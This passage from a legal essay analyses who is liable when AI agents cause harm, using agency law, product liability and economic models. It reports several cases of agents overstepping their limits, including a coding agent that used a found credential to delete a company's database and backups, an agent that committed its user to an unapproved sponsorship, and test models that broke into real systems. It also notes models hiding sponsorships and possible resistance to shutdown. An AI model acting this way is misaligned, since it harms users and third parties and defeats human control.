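If the harmful step was an unauthorised means to the user's goal, Yao treats the case as delegation and compares the program to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a roofer specifies the result, leaves the methods to the roofer, and is generally not liable if those methods are careless. If nothing in the log connects the step to the user's goal, or the program adopted a new aim that the user never saw, Yao treats the case as drift, in which the user is not liable and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. A missing confirmation step does not change the category, but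 it counts against whoever should have built it in.

An incident can change category partway through. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack after its code contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, respond to activity on the coding site GitHub and write a blog, and had not reviewed the post. Yao classifies the original assignment as delegation, and thinks the agent moved towards drift when it turned criticism of its code into an attack on a person. The agent also published the post without review, which raises a question about design because someone had built or configured it to publish without asking.

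The log is less neutral than this procedure suggests, because the program itself wrote the declared subgoals, and they may not explain what it did. Yao recognises a different problem, that the developer or deployer often controls the log and may also be the defendant. Courts could respond by drawing conclusions against a company whose records are missing or incomplete. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against decided cases.

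### The Davos sponsorship

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny technology company in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, the agent spent the night finding and messaging people connected with the event. After a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland, it got Heyneman a place, but it also agreed, against his original instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship he could not afford. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend.

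If the agent had been human, the organisers' claim to the 24,000 francs would have been doubtful. Actual authority would depend on exactly what Heyneman had written. Andrew Lee, whose company built the agent, told CBS News in *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that such problems can arise when a user gives conflicting instructions. But even an ambiguous request for a speaking slot would hardly lead a reasonable assistant to think that the founder of a tiny company wanted to spend $31,000 without being consulted.

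Apparent authority would depend on what the businessman knew. If he thought he was dealing with Heyneman's assistant, Heyneman would need to have given him some reason to believe that the assistant could agree to a sponsorship. Access to a messaging account seems a weak reason for a commitment of that size. If he thought he was writing to Heyneman, Mik's objection applies, because the businessman saw only one party. Heyneman would then seem to have made the promise, and would need some other reason not to be bound by it.

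Heyneman probably did not ratify the sponsorship either. He told the organisers that he could not pay, and the later payment was for attending. As in *Siener*, accepting something related to an unauthorised deal does not necessarily ratify it.

Yao's questions make the issue what Heyneman had delegated. He had set a goal, and a sponsorship is a recognisable way to get a speaking slot, so the agent was not pursuing an aim of its own. But he had not approved the expense, and the agent made a legal and financial commitment without asking him to confirm it. Yao would therefore consider whether the agent had spending caps, limited authority or a step that required approval. If it had none of these, the developer or deployer might be liable. If Heyneman had knowingly given it general power to make contracts or payments, he might bear part of the loss.

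The organisers' claim against Heyneman for 24,000 francs depends on the agent's authority, so Yao's analysis does not settle it. The control test for independent contractors determines who pays for torts, but a contractor with authority can still bind a client to a contract. A lawyer, for example, decides how to negotiate a settlement, but an authorised settlement binds the client. Yao's framework is more useful for a claim by Heyneman against the company that made the agent.

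### A contractor nobody can sue

The comparison with a contractor has other problems. When a roofer carelessly drops a slate on a neighbour's car, the neighbour can sue the roofer but usually not the homeowner. If the roofer is a program, the neighbour cannot sue it, so Yao puts the developer or deployer in the roofer's place and compares that company to someone who equips a contractor with dangerous tools. Holding the company liable may be sensible, but the reason is that it designed the program and could have limited it, which would be just as true if the user had directed every step.

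It is also doubtful that the user is more like a contractor's client than an employer. Yao emphasises that the user did not direct the means, but the right to direct the work is enough to make a principal an employer, even if the principal never uses it. A user who could have told the agent whom to contact, how much to offer and when to stop looks more like an employer who left an employee unsupervised. The user's control may be limited because the developer also shaped how the program behaves, but that is a different argument from saying that the user's instruction was vague. If a vague instruction were enough to make the user a client, users could reduce their risk of liability by supervising less. Yao partly avoids this by holding users responsible for autonomy that they knowingly grant.

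The comparison with a frolic is weaker still. An employer does not pay for a driver's weekend at the seaside because the driver was pursuing a private purpose, and the injured person can sue the driver. A program has no weekend. When it does something bizarre, it is often still pursuing the assigned goal badly, and under the American Law Institute's definition a court might never find that it was on a frolic. (A closer match would be a program that a fraudster has tricked into serving the fraudster's purposes.)

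Yao replaces the employee's purpose with the chain of steps in the log, which a court can at least examine. But almost anything can be a means to something. A program may insult a supplier to get a discount, and a court cannot tell from the log whether that counts as an ordinary means to an end.

Yao's main example of drift, a companion chatbot that gradually began to encourage a vulnerable user to self-harm, is far removed from employment. Yao concludes that liability passes from the user to the developer, but the user was the victim and was never liable. Product liability explains the developer's liability without any comparison to a straying employee.

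### The café at both boundaries

In version A, no reasonable assistant with a 500-euro limit would think it could sign the contract, so the roaster has to rely on apparent authority. If the owner had opened a trade account for the program and named it as the café's buyer, without mentioning a limit, the roaster could probably enforce the contract. If the program had only emailed the roaster and described itself as the buyer, the owner could probably refuse.

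The owner could still lose that defence by ratifying the contract, and probably would by reading it and then serving the first delivery to customers. If the owner served the coffee without knowing about the contract, they have not agreed to eleven more months, though the café would presumably have to pay for what it used.

These rules apply to the program directly if it is an agent by Teubner's test. Under the common-law test it is a tool, and the owner's limit matters only through the rules on mistakes and surprises. Yao would call the contract an unauthorised means to an authorised goal, because the program was authorised to buy coffee but bought too much. The developer might have to compensate the owner if the program had no confirmation step, but the roaster's right to 18,000 euros would still depend on authority.

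In version B, the owner might be liable even without having permitted the program to accuse a rival supplier, because an employee can commit a tort within the scope of employment without permission. A court would ask whether the accusation served the café's purposes. If the program made it to push prices down, it did serve them, and an employer would have to pay damages. If the log contains no reason for the accusation, a court would have little basis for calling the post a frolic, because a program, unlike a human employee, has no private grudges to act on.

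Under Yao's framework, the owner would often escape liability. If the log connects the accusation to the search for cheaper coffee, the program resembles a contractor, and the owner is not automatically liable for its methods. If nothing connects them, the program has drifted, and the developer is strictly liable. The owner might share the blame if they ignored warning signs or knowingly let the program post without review, though Yao does not think a general permission to post covers defamation.

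Beckers and Teubner would make the owner pay whether or not the log connects the accusation to the coffee, provided their conditions are met.

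## Which of several parties is the principal

The café owner gave the program its task, but other companies decided much of how the program carries it out. One company trained the language model, and another turned it into a purchasing assistant by writing instructions that the owner never sees and connecting it to suppliers and a bank. Either company may be able to change the program without telling the owner. A human assistant normally has one employer, so a court knows whom to treat as the principal. For AI agents, writers have proposed treating the user, the companies behind the software, or whoever had the most control as the principal, and some think that nobody quite fits the role.

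### The user alone

Beckers and Teubner put principal-agent liability on the user alone. They argue that each party that helps build or run an algorithm creates a different risk and should answer only for the risk it took on. The café owner chose to let a program make decisions, so the owner answers for the program's wrongful decisions. The manufacturer answers under product liability law for the risks of programming, making and monitoring the software.

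Critics, including Pablo Sanz Bayón in a paper on automated investment advice, think this shifts too much risk to the user. The European Parliament also disagreed, and in a resolution of October 2020 it distinguished the front-end operator, who runs an AI system and benefits from it, from the back-end operator, who continuously defines its features and supplies data and support. Under the Parliament's draft rules, a victim could have claimed the full amount from either operator. The operator who paid could then have recovered a share from the other, depending on how much control each had over the risk.

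Beckers and Teubner reply that such proposals overlook the specific risk that the user accepted by delegating. But earlier in the same article, they reject strict liability partly because programmers and producers also create risks, so holding the operator exclusively liable would be wrong. To hold both positions, they must assume that a court can separate the risk of delegating from the risk of bad design.

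Software updates make it difficult to identify the principal. Suppose the café's program buys coffee sensibly from January to March. In April the developer releases a version that is better at almost everything but more willing to sign long contracts. The owner made no new decision, and the new version may not be defective. It seems a stretch to say that the owner accepted this risk in January. Employers don't usually face this problem, because other companies don't retrain their staff without their knowledge.

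The rule is practical because a victim can usually find out whose program it was and does not have to study the software industry before suing. That justifies letting the victim sue the user, but not barring the victim from suing anyone else as principal. The Parliament's version would have kept the user as a defendant and added another.

It can also be unclear who the user is. In the dispute over the investment computer K1, Beckers and Teubner treat the broker as the user, not the investor whose money K1 was trading. Their "user" is therefore whoever uses the algorithm to do their own job, which can be a company that sells a service and has an AI agent perform it. The rule thus holds ordinary customers responsible less often than its wording suggests. But a court must then decide whether the café bought a purchasing service or a program for doing its own purchasing, and many subscriptions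 could be described either way.

### Shadow principals

Lior, who would apply the employer's rule to AI, looks for the party that supervises and controls it. That party could be the user or the company that runs the software on its own servers and can change or stop it.

Lee, a law scholar at George Washington University, calls developers the "shadow principals" of AI agents. In Lee's account, developers have a persistent, extensive and obscured, though incomplete, influence on an agent that purportedly acts for the user. Lee argues that shadow principals undermine the goals of agency law. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) used the phrase a few months before Lee did, for a wider group that includes platforms and advertisers.

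Agency law recognises hidden principals. If a collector sends someone to an auction to bid under the bidder's own name, the collector is an undisclosed principal and is bound by the purchase. The collector is hidden from the auctioneer, but the bidder knows who is giving the orders. A shadow principal, by contrast, may be hidden from the user, who is supposed to be in charge.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues conclude in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that it is indeterminate who counts as the principal. One company trains the model, another may host it, a third writes the software around it, and others supply the tools it uses. Agency law depends on control, but the user can neither see nor change the model's weights, hidden instructions and safety filters, which partly control what the agent does.

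Cheong and colleagues argue that an AI agent differs from a human one because a provider directly shapes the AI agent's reasoning through training and filtering. An employer cannot observe an employee's reasoning either, and did not choose the employee's upbringing, but they respond that a human agent's reasoning is at least the agent's own, even if outsiders can offer money or arguments. They cite a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues, who tested 23 language models on commercial recommendations. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

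Influence alone does not make someone a principal, who must also be able to give the agent new instructions as the work proceeds. A medical school greatly influences a doctor, but people don't sue it as the doctor's employer. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download resembles the medical school, because it cannot give instructions to a copy running on the café's own computer. A developer that hosts the model and can change its instructions at any time has much more of the control that agency law requires.

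That developer is the principal only if the agent also acts on the developer's behalf, which is the other half of the definition. The program acts for the café's owner when it buys coffee, but if it passes over a cheaper roaster because of a hidden instruction to favour a partner, it also acts for whoever wrote the instruction. It may therefore be better to identify the principal for each decision than for the program as a whole. A hidden instruction is difficult to prove, since it is usually on the defendant's servers.

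American law also addresses employees with two bosses. If a firm hires out a digger with its driver, and the driver breaks a gas pipe on the customer's site, both firms may have had some right to direct the work. The American Law Institute's rules would allocate liability to the employer better placed to prevent the injury. Cheong and colleagues think the employer's rule fits AI badly, but they consider its underlying idea sound and would also place liability on whoever is best placed to manage the risk. That might be the company that wrote the software around the model if a program signs absurd contracts, and it would probably be the program's owner if it posts insults because the owner told it to be aggressive.

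### The provider as the agent

An earlier version of *Agents Aren't Agents*, by Cheong and colleagues, compares several ways of assigning the roles. If a traveller asks an airline's booking agent for a flight under $300, the traveller is a third party, because the agent belongs to the airline. In another example, an author hires LitAI, an imaginary literary agency that uses software to approach publishers. The author is the principal, and LitAI, the company, is the agent.

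In the LitAI case, the paper concludes that the only plausible arrangement is for LitAI to be the agent and take full responsibility for the software. It rejects treating the software as a subagent, someone an agent appoints to do part of the job, because a subagent must be personally liable and must put the author's interests above LitAI's.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests the same arrangement for software that carries out transactions. The customer could be the principal and the provider the agent, and a court would examine what authority the provider had and how it presented that authority to outsiders. This avoids the problem that software cannot consent or pay damages, since a company can do both.

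If the provider were a café owner's agent, the owner could sue it for disloyalty or for exceeding its instructions, but would still be bound by contracts that the provider had authority to make. For accidents and defamation, though, the provider would probably count as an independent contractor, like a roofer. The victim would then usually have to sue the provider rather than the owner, which is nearly the opposite of what Beckers and Teubner want.

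Many providers would deny that they had agreed to act for anyone. A denial in the terms of service would not settle the matter, but a company that sells identical software to a million customers, without promising to follow each one's instructions, could reasonably argue that it supplies a product. *Agents Aren't Agents* also points out that contracts can modify an agent's duties, and that providers often use their terms to cap liability and require arbitration.

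### *Mobley v. Workday*

Many large employers screen job applicants with personnel software sold by Workday. In a California lawsuit, Derek Mobley says that employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that it discriminates by race, age and disability. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that Mobley claims that Workday was the employers' agent, and does not claim that it was his employer or prospective employer.

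The federal statutes on employment discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agents, so a claimant can sue the agent directly. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss Mobley's claim against Workday as an agent because, if his allegations were true, employers had delegated to Workday a traditional part of hiring, deciding whom to reject. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these statutes, had supported Mobley on the motion.

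In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally let Mobley bring the age claim on behalf of other applicants in the same position. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Lin ruled on 22 June 2026 that Workday could also be liable under California law, even to people in other states, because it allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software picks up indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment history. Workday replied that the claims are false and that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

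*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, which has more than 15,000 members. If Workday succeeds, the applicants will have to sue individually. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

In *Mobley*, the alleged agent is Workday, a company, and the principals are the employers that bought its software. The ruling is therefore compatible with the tool view, although people sometimes cite it as a decision that AI can be a legal agent. It also depends on the wording of particular statutes, so it does not help someone who wants to sue a developer over a coffee contract.

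Mobley weakens the idea that a developer can leave liability to its customers. Workday's influence over hiring is much like the influence Lee attributes to shadow principals, and Mobley can make the company liable without calling it a principal. Employers can still be liable too. Mills reports that since October 2026 a Connecticut statute has barred employers from citing software's involvement as a defence to a discrimination claim, much as California's AB 316 does for AI in general. An applicant may therefore have claims against both the employer and the vendor.

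### Chains of agents

AI agents increasingly give work to other AI agents. The café's program might ask one company's agent to find roasters and another company's agent to translate their terms. If the second agent mistranslates "per quarter" as "per month", the café may end up with three times as much coffee as it wanted.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, examine such chains under American law. A coordinating agent, which they call an orchestrator, divides the task among subagents, and the person who started the task may communicate only with the orchestrator. A principal can be liable for carelessly choosing or supervising an agent. When the orchestrator picks the subagents itself, Gabison and Xian think a claim of careless supervision fits better than one of careless selection. The amount of supervision should depend on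 the risk. Someone who lets an agent design a public library and order the building materials should watch it more closely than someone who lets an agent book a holiday.

Gabison and Xian expect the software provider to be liable in most cases, although the rule depends on whether a court treats the agent as a product or a service. If a product is defective, the provider is usually liable however careful it was. For a service, the victim must prove the provider was careless. They also warn that making only the orchestrator liable would give nobody a reason to improve the subagents.

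Courts could divide the damages according to how much each provider contributed, but that requires expensive experts and may be impossible. When courts cannot separate the causes, they tend to use joint and several liability, under which each responsible party owes the victim the full amount. The victim can then sue the translation company for the café's whole loss and leave it to pursue the others for their shares. This helps the victim but exposes a small company to the whole loss even if its software did only one step in a hundred. Gabison and Xian therefore recommend that the parties agree in advance how to share the cost. Such an agreement is realistic between two large companies, but less so when an orchestrator finds the translator a second before hiring it.

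A platform where agents from several companies interact could also be liable, depending on how much control it exercises. But a platform that monitors the agents for fraud exercises more control than one that doesn't, so this test could penalize it for taking precautions. A court would have to avoid that, perhaps by asking how much control the platform could have exercised rather than how much it did.

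In human agency law, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. An AI orchestrator cannot take on that responsibility, so someone else must, and the question is again whether that should be its user or its provider.

### Europe's rules on defective software

For some kinds of harm, the European Union makes manufacturers liable regardless of who the principal was. Its new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, as does a company that substantially modifies the system outside the original manufacturer's control. If a defective component caused the harm, the component's maker can be liable too. A victim can claim the full amount from any of the liable companies.

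Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot escape liability by proving that its software was safe when sold if a later update within its control made it defective. Courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. Cheong and colleagues mention the directive as a way to address the gap between what companies and victims know.

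This supports Beckers and Teubner's view that product liability can deal with the risks of manufacturing and maintenance, but it also confirms their complaint that product liability leaves gaps. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or lost data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. A business therefore cannot use it to recover money lost because an agent made a bad bargain.

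The European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help with fault-based claims against both the providers and the users of AI systems. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against a careless user therefore still depend mostly on national law, although the EU has harmonised claims against manufacturers.

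### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, described the incident online the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. By Crane's account, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login failed. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a credential, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single command. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups.

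The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explaining that the command carried a valid credential, so the system ran it as it would have run a command from any other program. Crane says that PocketOS had created the credential only to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete anything. According to Crane, it could do so because Railway did not offer credentials with limited powers. Abdelwahab says that narrower credentials existed, but concedes that Railway's process did not make it obvious which one to pick.

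Four companies had some control over what happened:

| Company | Role | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | User | The task, the project's safety rules, and the file containing the credential |
| Cursor | Maker of the coding tool | The agent's standing instructions and its safeguards |
| Anthropic | Developer of the model | The model's training |
| Railway | Host of the data | What a credential could do, and whether anyone could undo a deletion |

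Crane blames Cursor and Railway and leaves the question of the model developer's responsibility to a later article. PocketOS had contacted lawyers. When Railway restored the data, neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a comparable statement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, lists PocketOS and Crane as the deployers, although they also lost the data.

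Beckers and Teubner's rule is fairly easy to apply to the rental businesses. PocketOS had promised them working software and used the agent to maintain it, so PocketOS is the user and would have to compensate them if the other conditions were met, even if it had been careful. One of those conditions may not be met, because Crane lists several earlier cases in which Cursor had done something destructive against instructions. A general tendency to do this was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted this deletion.

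The rule seems to give PocketOS no remedy for its own loss, because PocketOS is both the principal and the victim. PocketOS could try to argue that Cursor was providing a programming service and had delegated it to the agent, as the broker delegated trading to K1. Cursor would answer that it had sold a tool. *Agents Aren't Agents* uses Cursor as an example and says that no agency relationship arises when Cursor updates someone's blog, because it works under the user's name. On that reasoning, deleting the database was PocketOS's own act.

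Lee's idea of a shadow principal is more useful for explaining divided loyalty, as when a shopping agent favours a sponsor, than for explaining a mistake that benefited nobody, such as this deletion. Cursor and Anthropic shaped the agent's behaviour, but the deletion did not serve any hidden interest of theirs. By Crane's account, both the project's rules and Cursor's instructions prohibited this sort of action.

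When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it produced a list of the rules it had broken and a statement that it had guessed. Crane treats this as a confession. A court should be more cautious, because a model's explanation of its own reasoning can be plausible but wrong, as research cited by Cheong and colleagues shows. The command and the record of which credential the agent used are better evidence.

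Railway may have been the company that could most easily have prevented the loss. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but deletion commands sent by software took effect immediately. Railway applied the same delay to those commands after the incident. Gabison and Xian discuss the economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. Railway is a strong candidate under this principle, and PocketOS is another candidate because it left a powerful credential where the agent could find it. But Railway neither set the agent a task nor shaped how it worked, so no principal-agent theory applies to it. PocketOS would have to rely on its contract with Railway or on ordinary negligence law. The new EU directive would not have helped even if it had applied, because PocketOS is a company and the data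 were for business.

### Developers testing their own models

The principal is much easier to find when one company has all the roles. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

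A developer that tests its own model has trained it, assigned its task and chosen its environment. The developer is therefore the user under Beckers and Teubner's rule and the party in control on Lior's approach. Lee's distinction between the user and a shadow principal no longer matters, because the developer fills both roles. If an outside contractor had set up the test, a victim might also be able to sue the contractor, but the developer would still be an obvious defendant.

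The victims would have a good case even on the tool view, because it looks careless to connect a model to the real internet while it is trying to break into systems. Anthropic also judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. If a court could assess the models' conduct as well as the developer's, that finding would support a claim even if nobody was at fault for the configuration error.

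### The companies behind the café's program

In version A, the roaster wants 18,000 euros from the café and usually has no reason to care who else influenced the program. The program signed in the café's name, so the café is the principal for the contract if anyone is.

The companies behind the program matter more if one of them caused the overspending. Suppose the maker of the purchasing assistant had a secret deal with the roaster and instructed the program to favour its contracts. If a human buyer had taken a secret commission from the roaster, the café could generally cancel the contract. It would make sense to give the owner the same right here, even though the commission went to the maker rather than the program. If there was no such deal and the program chose badly, the owner's claim against the maker would depend on their contract, which the maker probably wrote.

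In version B, the rival supplier wants damages for a false accusation. Under Beckers and Teubner's rule, only the café, as owner, is liable as principal. The Parliament's idea of shared liability, if it covered this kind of harm, would let the supplier also claim from the developer that maintained the program, and the café and the developer would divide the damages according to how much control each had. If the café can pay, the supplier gets the same amount under both rules. If the café cannot pay, exclusive liability leaves the supplier with a judgment it cannot collect, unless it can prove that the developer was careless or find another ground for suing it.

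## Whether making the principal pay produces enough care

A café that cannot pay damages leaves its victim uncompensated, and it also has less reason to prevent the harm because it has less to lose. Economists judge liability rules mainly by how they affect this incentive to prevent harm. They want people to take each precaution that costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent, and no precautions that cost more. Making the principal pay achieves this only if the principal has enough money to lose and can influence the agent's behavior.

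### The haulage firm and its driver

Sykes, in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), compares personal liability, under which only the agent pays for the agent's wrongs, with vicarious liability, under which the victim can collect from the agent, the principal or both. The choice would hardly matter if agents could always pay and contracts cost nothing to write and enforce. Under either rule, a haulage firm and its driver would probably reach the same agreement about who should bear the cost of accidents.

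Most drivers could not pay for a serious accident. Under personal liability, a driver with few savings has little to lose, so he takes too little care. The firm that employs him profits because victims bear part of the cost of its accidents, and it may prefer drivers who cannot pay. Haulage also seems cheaper than it is, so firms do too much of it. Vicarious liability makes the firm bear the full cost, which gives it a reason to make its drivers careful, or to run fewer lorries if it can't make them careful.

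How well this works depends largely on what the firm can observe. If it can cheaply check how fast its drivers go, it can order them to slow down and dismiss those who don't. If it finds out only after an accident, it has to rely on bonuses for avoiding accidents and penalties for having them, and penalties do little to deter someone with no money. Vicarious liability could even make such a driver less careful, since a firm that expects to pay damages may pay lower wages, which leaves the driver with less to lose. Sykes thinks the benefits nearly always outweigh this effect. In some jobs the effect may not occur, because an accident could kill the agent too.

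The principal is also usually better placed to bear a loss. A large firm can spread it over many agents or shareholders, and can buy insurance more cheaply than each agent could. Sykes notes that the agent is sometimes better placed, as when a passenger (in economic terms, the principal) pays a railway company to carry them. A café owner who subscribes to a purchasing program is in a similar position to the passenger, because the company that sells the program is probably richer and could spread a loss over thousands of customers.

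A program has no money, so no one has a financial reason to take care unless someone else has to pay. This is a strong argument for holding someone other than the program liable, but not for choosing its user over its developer.

### Principals who cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) considers people who cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat a $100,000 judgment as if it were for $30,000, since they cannot lose more than they have. They may therefore take up an activity that is not worth its risks, and take too little care over it.

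The problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence. In Shavell's model, people who are strictly liable take no care if they own very little, and more care as their wealth increases. Under a negligence rule, they start to take proper care at lower wealth, because taking proper care frees them from liability altogether, while under strict liability it only makes them less likely to have to pay.

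The employer's rule holds the principal strictly liable for the agent's wrongs, but a small business that uses a program may take more care under a rule that excuses careful users. But such a rule requires courts to determine what proper care would have been, and it leaves the responsibility gap open.

Insurance does not automatically solve the problem. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses that they would never have had to pay. Many people in this position buy too little cover or none. A legislature could make insurance compulsory, which would at least make them pay for the risk they create. But compulsory insurance improves care only if the insurer can see how careful its customers are and charge them accordingly. Otherwise the insured person no longer has anything to lose and, in Shavell's model, takes no care.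 An insurer could easily check whether a café's program needs approval before it signs a contract, but would find it much harder to check whether the owner reads the contracts before approving them.

Shavell also considers extending liability to someone connected with the person who caused the harm, as vicarious liability does. This reduces risk to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control the behaviour. A hospital that runs its own diagnostic program may have both. The café owner may have little of either, though the developer may well have plenty.

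### Pay, supervision and punishment

Employers steer people with pay, supervision and the threat of punishment. Kolt gives several reasons to doubt that these methods will work on software. A bonus motivates someone who wants money, but a program pursues whatever objective its developers gave it. Developers could perhaps give a program the objective of increasing its own wealth, but that objective would conflict with its user's interests, and agency law exists largely to control such conflicts.

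Incentives also address the wrong problem. A chief executive may harm shareholders out of self-interest, whereas an AI agent often does harm because it is not good enough at an unfamiliar task. For example, rewarding Air Canada's chatbot for good performance would not have stopped it from misstating the airline's refund policy.

Supervising AI agents is difficult because people buy them to save work, and someone who checks every step loses most of that benefit. The agents may also work too fast for anyone to follow. For some tasks, such as running an online shop, it is hard to tell at the time whether a decision was good. A second program could watch the agent, but it might fail in the same ways, and people who trusted it might stop checking for themselves. Even when supervision finds a problem, someone still has to fix it.

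Punishment does not deter a program either. Its user can switch it off, but this is expensive if a business depends on it, and Kolt says some agents might resist being shut down.

These are good reasons not to treat software like an employee, but they count less against vicarious liability, which acts on the principal's incentives. A haulage firm can fit its lorries with speed limiters instead of trying to motivate its drivers to slow down, and a café owner can withdraw the program's permission to sign contracts. In some respects software is easier to observe than a person. Kolt points out that it can record its own activity automatically, and that researchers can run experiments on it that they couldn't run on a human agent. A user who cannot make a program safe can stop using it, which is sometimes the best precaution.

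Kolt's argument therefore matters most when the person who pays cannot make the program more competent, which is true of most users of commercial software but not of the companies that train it.

To allocate liability, Kolt would consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to compensate for it. A court could look at who had seen the safety tests, who could change the design, and who had the money and expertise to do so. Kolt prefers this to a test based on how much control someone actually exercised, because under that test operators could escape liability by leaving their programs unsupervised.

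Agency law holds an agent with special skills to a higher standard of care. By analogy, a program built for medical advice should meet a higher standard than a general chatbot that gives the same advice. This seems fair, but Kolt also warns that it might discourage rich developers from making specialised programs and leave the work to companies with less money to spend on safety.

### What users can find out

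*Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (Dowding and Taylor 2024) applies the economic model to people who rely on algorithms to make or assist their decisions. It covers only harm to these users, but liability makes harm to outsiders a loss for the user too. If a café has to pay for the harm its program's false accusations do to a rival, the owner has a reason to look for a safer program.

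An owner who has to pay for the harm an algorithm does may not be able to tell how it will behave. Dowding and Taylor take from Burrell three reasons why algorithms are opaque: companies keep them secret, most people lack the training to understand them, and some are so large and complex that even their designers don't know exactly how they work. A company can address the secrecy by letting a trusted auditor inspect its program, which nobody can do with an employee's mind. But even with every line of code, the auditor may still be unable to predict how a large neural network will behave.

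Closer supervision can make decisions worse. Dowding and Taylor cite a study in which a program detected deceptive statements better than people did, but its accuracy fell when people could overrule it. In another study, dermatologists and a program classified suspected skin cancers more accurately together than either did alone. A court should therefore be slow to assume that overruling a program was careful or that letting its decision stand was careless.

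Dowding and Taylor conclude that users need institutions that produce and share information, so that people can compare algorithms and decide whether to use one at all. A café owner who cannot examine a neural network could still compare the published error rates of three purchasing programs. Liability would then have more effect, because an owner who wanted to avoid paying damages would know which program to choose.

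Some organisations have reasons to withhold such information, and they often say that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or let people game the system. Cofone and Strandburg, in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), accept that these risks can be real but argue that secrecy can also hide bias, inefficiency or shirking. In their principal-agent model, the agent is the organisation that makes decisions with the algorithm, and it may serve its own interest instead of the public's.

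Cofone and Strandburg propose looking for signs of selfish design in the algorithm's mistakes. Suppose a bank's program rejects many applicants who would have repaid a loan but hardly ever accepts one who defaults. The first kind of mistake mainly hurts applicants, and the second hurts the bank. The imbalance does not prove that the bank designed the program selfishly, because defaults may cost it much more than lost customers. But a marked imbalance like this, or a strong disparity between social groups, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the bank could rebut. The bank might have to describe its training data and main design choices, perhaps only to certain people or in stages.

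The proposal concerns transparency rather than damages, but secrecy also weakens liability. If secrecy means victims can prove only half of their cases, a company expects to pay for only half of the harm it causes, so it has less reason to prevent that harm.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much depends on who pays. Suppose a program can cause a loss of 1,000 to an outsider. The user spends *x* on care, for instance by checking the program's work, and the developer spends *y*, for instance on testing. The probability of the loss is

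0.5 − 0.02(√*x* + √*y*).

Without any care, the probability of a loss is one half and the expected loss is 500. Each further unit of spending on care helps less than the one before. The best outcome has the lowest total cost, counting both parties' spending and the expected loss. The table compares it with the outcome when each party considers only its own costs and cannot make a deal with the other.

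| Who pays for the loss | User spends | Developer spends | Probability of loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 300 |
| User alone | 100 | 0 | 0.3 | 400 |
| Half each | 25 | 25 | 0.3 | 350 |

If the user alone pays, the developer has no reason to spend anything on precautions. Beckers and Teubner's rule of exclusive user liability would come close to this, although product liability would still give the developer some reason to take care. If each pays half, both have a reason to take care, but each gets only half the benefit of its own precautions and so takes too few.

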